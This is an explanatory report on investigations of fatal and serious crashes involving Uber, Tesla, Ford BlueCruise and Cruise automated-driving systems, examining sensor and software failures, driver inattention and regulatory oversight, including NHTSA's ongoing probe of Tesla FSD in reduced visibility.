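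However, physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In separate tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds of up to 37 mph.

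City Safety was far simpler than the system that replaced it. It did not have to plan a route or predict the behaviour of everything on the road, and it was allowed to brake to reduce the severity of an impact. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all its capabilities.

### Did the car "not see her"?

The car's radar and lidar both detected Herzberg, contrary to the common claim that the car did not see her. Radar detected her about 107 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later at roughly 100 metres, close to the limit of its stated range. The system then tracked something at her position until the crash. Better sensors might have helped the classifier, but the software already had her position and was not using it properly.

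The claim has more basis for the cameras. In recordings from the driving system's forward camera and a separate dashboard camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Her white shoes appear first, followed by the wheel rims of her bicycle. She was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. A viewer of the dashboard video could reasonably conclude that she stepped out of darkness, and Vasquez gave police a similar account. Billeaud and Snow (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, report that Vasquez said Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

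The video does not reliably show what a person could have seen. Four days after the crash, police returned at the same time of night. An officer in dark clothing similar to Herzberg's stood at the edge of the road with a bicycle while another drove the crash vehicle towards the site at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. NTSB investigators at the test found the street lighting sufficient and the visibility considerably better than in the recording. The driver knew what to look for and was moving slowly, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally see a pedestrian. But Herzberg was only 107 metres away when radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the view between her and the driver's seat.

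### The operator and her supervision

Vasquez was looking down for most of the time when she could have prevented the crash. She had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme, at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked in that direction for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving system, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

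The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The lower figure allows for a curve before the crash site, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. Once the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was in an ordinary driver's field of view. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

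Supervising an automated vehicle is hard because people tend to stop watching closely when a system rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. Research cited by the NTSB found that they detect failures less well as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, but complacency only partly explains her behaviour. She deliberately broke Uber's rules by streaming a programme, and she had once looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB describes that glance as deliberate distraction, yet also calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true, so a company that relies on human monitors has to plan for deliberate distraction as well as complacency.

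Uber had weakened its safeguards against operator inattention. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record how the system behaved. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made recording events easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. No second person was there to notice a hazard or to see that the operator was watching television.

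A camera in the car filmed the operator. Uber said that managers spot-checked the footage, but it could not document how often, and supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy through these checks. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

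### Cause and responsibility

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which resulted from an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

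The NTSB addresses the software's errors in its separate findings rather than naming them in its probable cause statement. The findings criticise Uber for failing to manage the system's known limitations and for restricting emergency braking. This separation makes some sense for a test vehicle, because the developer expects the software to fail and employs a person to catch the failures. By that reasoning, the person's failure is the last step before the crash. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, so "probable cause" is not a verdict on who was most at fault.

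The car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop comfortably, but the software lost her tracking history and predicted her path wrongly, which turned an avoidable conflict into an emergency. Of the four kinds of failure set out earlier, this was a misreading followed by a wrong response. The braking rules made the emergency worse, but by then even prompt braking within Uber's limits would probably have made the crash less severe rather than prevented it. An attentive safety driver would probably have prevented it whatever the software did.

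Correcting either the tracking or the supervision would probably have prevented the crash, so dividing the blame into percentages would be a mistake. The two failures were also connected. Uber accepted weaker automatic braking because it counted on the operator, then removed the second operator and seldom checked on the one who remained. In a driverless car, the same tracking error would have caused the crash on its own.

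### What Uber changed, and what followed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Its revised software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking, and it would brake hard to make a crash less severe as well as to prevent one. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on.

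At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The NTSB reported that the new software correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before it. This supports the view that the existing sensors were good enough. But Uber was testing its own software on a crash that its engineers had studied closely. The new version also contained multiple changes, so the result cannot show which mattered most.

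Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish introducing a formal safety management system, a process the company expected to take four to five years. In 2020, before that time was up, Uber announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora, another company in the field, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

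The NTSB's other recommendations concerned public oversight. It asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. Arizona had taken a light approach. Its oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

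Federal oversight of testing remains limited. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* lists no federal risk-management requirements for such tests and describes self-assessments as voluntary and not evaluated. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) finds that states have taken different approaches, with limited guidance from NHTSA.

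Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

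## Other crash investigations: bright sky, darkness and a pedestrian under the car

In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian but the software mishandled the data. This section examines whether the same was true in five other crashes, four involving driver assistance and one involving a driverless taxi. Investigators did not attribute any of the five to bad weather or to sun shining into a camera, unlike the 2023 crash in Rimrock, Arizona, in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian in sun glare.

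### Williston: a white trailer against a bright sky

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and an oncoming Tesla Model S drove under its trailer. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, at 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit.

Tesla said the following month that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. By that account, the failure was close to a lost signal, because the image had too little contrast to separate the trailer from the background.

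The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) emphasises the system's design, concluding that it missed the crossing truck and had never been designed to recognise one. Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. This was normal at the time. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its automatic braking was designed for crossing traffic in models up to 2016.

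The lighting only partly supports Tesla's account. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Sunlight did fall on the side of the trailer facing the car, which could have made the white paint about as bright as the sky. But the car was coming down a slope of about 2 percent, so from 150 metres away its camera would have been roughly level with the top of a standard trailer. Most of the trailer would have appeared against the ground beyond it, with more sky in the background as the car got closer.

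NHTSA's track tests after the crash are stronger evidence. Neither the Model S nor the Mercedes it tested responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path, although the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions. The bright sky in Williston may have made the trailer harder to detect, but a system with this design would probably have missed it in better light too.

The car's data aren't enough to determine how much the bright sky contributed to the crash. Tesla's software could brake for an object that the camera had detected but not classified, if the radar also detected it. The log records no such detection. It shows no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds, no warning and no braking. The images that investigators recovered from the camera came from an earlier, unrelated event. Of the four kinds of failure, misreading fits best. In ISO 21448 terms, it was an insufficiency in the specification,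 because every part worked as designed.

The truck driver and the Tesla driver had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage for so long. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software also allowed it on roads with junctions and driveways. The NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

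NHTSA closed its own investigation of 43,781 Teslas in January 2017. It found no defect, because the systems had performed as designed. The NTSB was asking whether that design was safe on the roads where drivers could use it.

### Delray Beach: a similar crash before sunrise

Nearly three years later, a Tesla Model 3 drove under another trailer in Florida. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the truck was leaving a farm's private road in Delray Beach and crossing the southbound lanes of a highway to turn left. The crash tore off the car's roof and killed the driver, Jeremy Banner. CFJC Today's *NTSB* (2019) called the crash "strikingly similar" to the one in Williston.

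However, this crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, before sunrise, so a brightly lit sky cannot explain it. The car was also a newer model with more cameras. Quartz's *Investigators found Autopilot was engaged in a Tesla crash in Florida* reports that Banner switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the impact and did not have his hands on the wheel for up to the last eight seconds. Land Line's *NTSB* reports that he was travelling at 68 mph in a 55 mph zone and that neither the video nor the car's data showed any evasive action by him or Autopilot.

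In its final report in 2020, the NTSB found that Autopilot had not consistently detected or tracked the truck. This was perhaps a less complete failure than in Williston. The NTSB gave almost the same probable cause as before, that the truck driver failed to yield and the car driver relied too much on the automation. This time it also criticised Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA for not developing a way to check that manufacturers did so.

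The second crash weakens any explanation of the first that depends on unusual lighting. It also shows the limits of a software update Tesla released between the crashes, in September 2016. The update made Autopilot warn drivers after their hands had been off the wheel for two or three minutes at highway speed, instead of up to five. That warning would not help a driver who had switched the system on ten seconds earlier. The underlying hazard also remained, because Autopilot could still run on roads where trucks cross, without reliably detecting them.

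### Ford BlueCruise: stopped cars at night

BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways at up to 80 mph, but they must keep watching the road. Early in 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart, and killed three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. The weather was clear and the roads were dry.

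In San Antonio, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a lit, straight highway. The view of the Honda was clear for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The module that should have recorded what the camera and radar detected saved no data about the crash, so nobody can tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or the software filtered it out.

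The same module did work in Philadelphia, where a Mach-E doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a Hyundai Elantra. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. A third car had just swerved around them. The module recorded these data for the last two seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Combined camera and radar data | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
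| 2.0 to 1.8 | About 64 to 57 m | A moving car 71 m ahead and to the right, probably the one that swerved | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | About 51 to 19 m | No vehicle | None |
| 0.4 | 15 m | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0 | 8 to 0 m | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 | Requests a warning, but no braking |

Emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The camera never registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from radar alone. Yet a low-resolution camera image saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead and the shape of a person beside it. Enough light was reaching the camera by then, which suggests the failure was in interpreting the image rather than capturing it. What the camera could pick out earlier is less clear. The image from two seconds before impact shows only distant lights or reflectors, and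 the swerving car may have blocked the view until about that time.

Earlier detection could have allowed the Mach-E to stop in time. Two seconds before impact, it was 64 metres away, and it could have stopped within that distance by braking at 1 g, which the NTSB considers typical for such a car on a dry road.

Part of the problem was a choice Ford made to avoid false alarms. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Many systems filter out stationary radar echoes for the same reason. So a driver could travel hands-free at between 65 and 80 mph with a cruise control that would not slow down for a broken-down car, even if the sensors detected it. The owner's manual did not mention this.

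That left emergency braking, which worked up to the car's top speed, according to the manual. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these. Darkness probably made detection harder for the camera, but the cruise control's 65 mph limit also applies in daylight. The Philadelphia crash therefore combined a misreading with a wrong response that Ford had designed into the system. The same design limit applied in San Antonio, but the perception failure there can't be classified because data are missing.

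Both cars also had a camera that monitored the driver, and both systems failed to detect the distraction. The San Antonio driver was looking at directions to a charging station on the central screen. The system warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset its five-second timer. It rated him as attentive in the last five seconds, when he looked at the road for a total of 0.4 seconds by one NTSB figure and about one second by another. The Philadelphia driver was probably holding her phone above the steering wheel, and the system counted her gaze as on the road. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the level at which the law presumes impairment.

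The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. For San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, it cited the driver's speed and the way Ford had combined its speed control with BlueCruise, which let her drive that fast in a work zone. It concluded that the cars' collision warning and emergency braking probably could not handle the circumstances of either crash. US and European safety programmes had tested these systems against a stopped car only at speeds up to about 50 mph.

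A federal standard will require most new cars from September 2029 to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and in the dark. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate. Even that could greatly reduce the impact speed. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph.

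NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The analysis covers about 129,000 Mach-Es and concerns the same weakness with stationary vehicles. Federal investigations were still open after the NTSB's meeting on 31 March 2026, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*. The NTSB has asked Ford to make emergency braking compulsory while BlueCruise is on, limit speeding and improve driver monitoring.

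### Cruise: a pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco. Unlike in the other four crashes, nobody was at the wheel to intervene. A human-driven car in the next lane had struck the woman first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

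Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find out why. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first car hit her. The robotaxi made its serious errors afterwards. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the robotaxi had hit her, and misjudged its own position.

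Together, these errors led the software to classify the frontal collision as a side impact and pull the car over. Because the car had hit a pedestrian, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Exponent found that one of the side cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person.

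As in Tempe, the car misinterpreted the scene and then responded wrongly. Just as it registered an impact, it lost track of a person who had been standing in front of it a moment earlier. Even without recognising her legs, a more cautious system could have treated those two events together as a reason not to move. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

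The crash also shows that the safety of a minimal risk condition depends on how accurately the system identifies what has just happened. Engineers may test a pull-over thoroughly in ordinary traffic and still not consider that a person could be trapped under the car. More training images of pedestrians walking or standing would not necessarily help in that case.

### What a single case can show

Case investigations are good at reconstructing a sequence of events. In Philadelphia, investigators could trace the system's behavior in steps of a fifth of a second, and in Williston, the sun's position and the track tests gave good reason to doubt the most obvious explanation. But a case cannot show how often a failure happens. The NTSB investigates crashes that are severe or raise new questions, and there are no comparable records of trips on which a truck crossed in front of a car using Autopilot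 and the driver braked. Two deaths under trailers in three years could mean that the failure was very rare, or that it was common and drivers usually corrected it.

Counting reported crashes only partly solves this problem. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford submitted 35 reports of driver assistance crashes under the Standing General Order, while Tesla submitted 2,439, or about 85 percent of the total from all manufacturers. Tesla's cars may crash more often with driver assistance on, but Tesla also learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes from data the cars transmitted. Ford's cars did not transmit whether their airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB concludes that the federal database probably misses many such crashes.

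Investigators also depend heavily on the manufacturer for evidence about what the system did. No commercially available tool could read the data in the Williston car, so the NTSB relied on Tesla to retrieve and interpret them. Ford technicians retrieved and decrypted the BlueCruise data, and without their help the police and the NTSB could not have established that the system was on. Outsiders can check such data only against other evidence, such as witnesses, tyre marks, police video and the recorders in other cars, though this does not mean that the data were wrong.

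Ford suggested that the module in San Antonio had recorded nothing because the car suddenly lost electrical power. But police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so it still had some power, and the NTSB could not determine why the recording had failed. In the Philadelphia case, data from the Elantra's recorder confirmed that it had been stationary for at least five seconds.

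The Cruise investigation was even less independent, since the company chose and paid the investigators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm behind the main report, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Exponent's technical analysis is public only in redacted form, and a later study by the safety researcher Koopman (2024) had to rely mostly on these two reports. Cruise had reason to seem open by then, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits. The department said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Exponent's findings are more credible because they reflect badly on its client, but outsiders cannot check them against the full data.

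Better recording rules would reduce this dependence. The European Union has required new car models since July 2022 to record the status of their safety systems before a crash, and it extended the rule to all new cars by July 2024. US rules don't require cars to record whether driver assistance was on. NHTSA planned to consider adding such data to its requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

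## The US defect investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been examining Tesla crashes that happened while Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver assistance system, was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. These conditions can obscure any camera's view of the road. NHTSA alleges that Tesla's software fails to detect when this happens and does not warn the driver in time.

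| Date | Step | Crashes | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031 | 4, one fatal | 2,410,002 |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002 | 9, one fatal | 3,203,754 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a 24-part information request | 9, one fatal | – |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September | – | – |

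The number of vehicles grew largely because NHTSA added the 2025 and 2026 model years. The count includes every Tesla in the United States that has ever had FSD activated, whether or not the system is used regularly.

### The crash near Rimrock

The one death occurred in November 2023 on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. Two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane, according to a police statement in an Associated Press report carried by KQED. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to direct traffic around the wreck. A 2021 Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene.

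TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* identifies the pedestrian killed as Johna Story and attributes the earlier collision to blinding sun glare. The Tesla, using FSD, struck her at high speed. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation technology.

Arizona police say the crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November, but NHTSA dates it 28 November. Time zones may explain the difference, because vehicle data are often recorded in Coordinated Universal Time, and 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in that system.

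In June 2025, Bloomberg published footage from the Model Y just before the crash. Axios said it illustrated the risk that sun or dust can blind FSD. The footage is good evidence of the conditions the car was driving into, but only the car's internal logs could show whether the software had detected the 4Runner or registered a problem with its cameras.

If glare also caused the first collision, people were struggling to see on that stretch of road too, so the crash does not show that FSD did worse than an ordinary driver would have. But a dazzled person knows they cannot see well and can slow down, whereas a driver assistance system can do so, or tell its driver to, only if its software detects that the cameras' view is impaired.

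Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. The dates suggest the crash prompted the update. Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on what FSD had detected or whether it was defective.

### The alleged defect

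NHTSA has narrowed its allegation since the case began. In October 2024, it described the problem as a failure of FSD's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. That wording could cover a car that detects fog and still drives too fast. By March 2026, NHTSA alleged that FSD's degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

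The change affects what would count as a remedy. Under the first wording, Tesla might have had to make FSD drive safely in glare or fog. Under the second, cameras that cannot see through glare might be acceptable if the software recognised the problem early and handed over to an alert driver. NHTSA does not allege that leaving out radar is itself a defect, although radar may affect how well the warnings work.

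A correct warning can come too late for the driver to stop. At 65 miles per hour, with the 1.5-second reaction time and the braking assumed earlier for fog, a car needs about 104 metres to stop. At that speed it would cover 104 metres in 3.6 seconds, so the alert has to sound at least that long before the car would reach an obstacle. If it sounds only 2 seconds before, the driver has about half a second to brake and hits the obstacle at roughly 57 miles per hour. A driver who first has to look up from something else has even less time to brake. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the degradation or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

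The software can warn the driver early without detecting the hidden car, because a washed-out image is reason enough for an alert, even on an empty road. Low sun also often stays in front of a car for minutes. This is why NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026 to report separately how long the system takes to recognise a visibility problem after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and disengage. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

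### What counts as reduced visibility

NHTSA defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne particles or light sources that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and the camera may adjust its exposure to handle a light source. The definition therefore excludes an ordinary wet night but includes low sun that still hides the road after the camera has adjusted its exposure.

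This definition depends on how conditions affect the system and sets no minimum visibility distance. The same fog could qualify for one version of FSD but not for a later one that works better in it. The definition suits an investigation into whether software can detect when it has reached its limits, but it makes the crashes hard for outsiders to count. A police officer can record fog or glare at the scene, but usually can't tell whether it stopped the software from classifying a car.

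The definition also means that the nine crashes do not include every crash FSD has had in bad weather or darkness. It would normally exclude a Tesla that hit a stopped car on a clear night, as the Fords using BlueCruise did.

### From four crashes to nine

The investigation began with four crashes that Tesla had reported under the Standing General Order. In its first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for every similar crash it knew of, any alerts about degraded visibility on the same drive, and the time between the last alert and the crash.

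By March 2026 the total had risen from four crashes to nine, one of which caused a death and another an injury. NHTSA had learned from Tesla's answers of additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system did not detect the degradation or alerted the driver too late. NHTSA found that in each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. The additional crashes probably include the five added to the total, though NHTSA does not explicitly link the two groups.

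That combination is worrying because degradation detection is supposed to protect the driver when the cameras miss something. FSD relies only on cameras to detect what is ahead, so the software that checks image quality may also fail to flag an image that hides a car. Suppose, for illustration, that the system misses a car once in 1,000 encounters and the check fails once in 100. If the two failures were independent, a missed car would go without a warning once in 100,000 encounters. If the check failed every time the system missed a car, this would happen once in 1,000 encounters. The crashes on record cannot show how closely the two failures are linked, because a prompt warning after the system misses a car may prevent a crash.

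Tesla's own analysis indicated that its update to the detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That does not mean the update would have prevented them. It might have produced a warning, or an earlier one, and the driver would still have needed to act on it. Tesla has an interest in presenting the update as effective, so its failure to claim an effect in the other six crashes suggests that the update would not have helped in those.

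NHTSA's concern now covers the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". But when it opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, so there is less public evidence against the updated version than against the original. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents, separate from the nine, that may be related. These could be more informative if some of the cars had the new software.

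There may be other crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD on in a uniform way. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. In July, NHTSA requested information on crashes in which FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before the crash, down from 30 seconds in 2024, but it also told Tesla to include cases where only a later assessment had identified poor visibility.

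### Missed warnings and false alarms

Tesla could make its detection system catch nearly every case of glare or fog by setting it to respond to the slightest loss of contrast. Drivers would then get warnings, or the car would slow down, on roads where the cameras could see clearly. Because poor visibility is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

In this invented example, the cameras are badly degraded for 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving. The table shows what happens at two settings, with each minute counted separately.

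| Setting | Degraded minutes detected | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: detects 95%, false alarm in 1% of clear minutes | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict: detects 70%, false alarm in 0.1% of clear minutes | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

The strict setting is much more pleasant for drivers, and they may take its alerts more seriously, but it misses six times as many dangerous minutes. A better detector could improve on both settings, but with any given detector, Tesla has to accept more missed dangers to reduce false alerts.

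Several of NHTSA's July questions concern this choice. The agency asked for the counts of correct and incorrect detections, and the classification thresholds, for two components that Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained. If a detector was trained on very few examples of dusty roads, adjusting its threshold may not help much. Another question covers every public release since April 2023 in which Tesla tried to reduce false braking or slowing related to reduced visibility. For each, NHTSA asked whether reducing false alarms led to more missed detections.

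False alarms are also a safety concern, since a car that brakes for no reason can be hit from behind. By May 2022, NHTSA (2022) had received 758 reports of unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed its investigation of the problem, which covered 695,000 vehicles, on 2 July 2026, the same day it sent Tesla the 24-part request about FSD. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. The investigation concerned unexpected braking in general and did not test a visibility detector, but it gives some reason to think that an occasional unnecessary slowdown is less dangerous than driving at full speed with a blinded camera.

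The form of the alert matters as well as its timing. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. The change could be reasonable if the old alert often sounded when nothing was wrong, because people learn to ignore false alarms. But without a chime, drivers who are not looking at the screen can miss the alert.

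The change cannot have contributed to the Rimrock crash, which happened the year before. Whether it contributed to any of the later crashes depends on which software each car was running and whether the system issued an alert. NHTSA has requested both details for every crash.

### The dispute over removing radar

When Tesla began removing radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021, it built the degradation detection system that NHTSA is investigating. It delivered the system to new and existing cars as a software update. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, Tesla engineers reportedly tried to dissuade chief executive Elon Musk from removing radar, warning that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes.

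Besides his public arguments about human eyesight and conflicting sensors, Musk defended the decision to use cameras without radar in private messages that Electrek published. He wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied that high-definition radars already existed, and Musk did not respond to that point.

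The argument about noise is serious for the radar that cars carried in 2021, whose blurred picture may have added more confusion than information on a clear day. But radar's average effect over all driving is a poor guide to its value in glare or fog, when the camera's signal gets much worse and the radar's barely changes. Adding radar could make a system slightly worse on most days and much better on the few when the cameras are impaired. Disagreement between the sensors would also be useful to a warning system, because a car that radar tracks but the cameras do not show is a reason to suspect the cameras, even if the software can't determine which sensor is right.

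Radar might not have prevented the Rimrock crash. The 4Runner had stopped, and many systems filter out radar echoes from stationary objects. The Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia had radar. Radar would have been more likely to help in crashes where the vehicle ahead was moving, or had been moving when the radar first detected it. NHTSA has not published enough about the other crashes to show how many were of that kind.

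The most discussed item in the July request is an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The agency has asked for the related messages, technical reports and test records, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. Its contents are not public, and the title alone is not evidence of what Tesla knew, though it has led to confident speculation.

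NHTSA has also asked Tesla for any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the switch to cameras, and for comparisons between versions. It asked about "regressions", a term Tesla uses as a performance measure in its internal documents. In software, a regression usually means that a change has made something worse. NHTSA also requested the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Comparisons like these could do more to settle the dispute than the nine crashes can. Tesla sold cars with and without radar, so it may have data that few outsiders could collect.

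### Direct photon counting and later updates

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described what it calls "direct photon counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture. Raw values don't help where the sun has saturated the pixels, so a claim as strong as "eliminates" would need test results to support it.

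The claim also covers only glare. Fog and dust remove contrast before the light reaches the camera, so the same technique would not solve the problem in those conditions.

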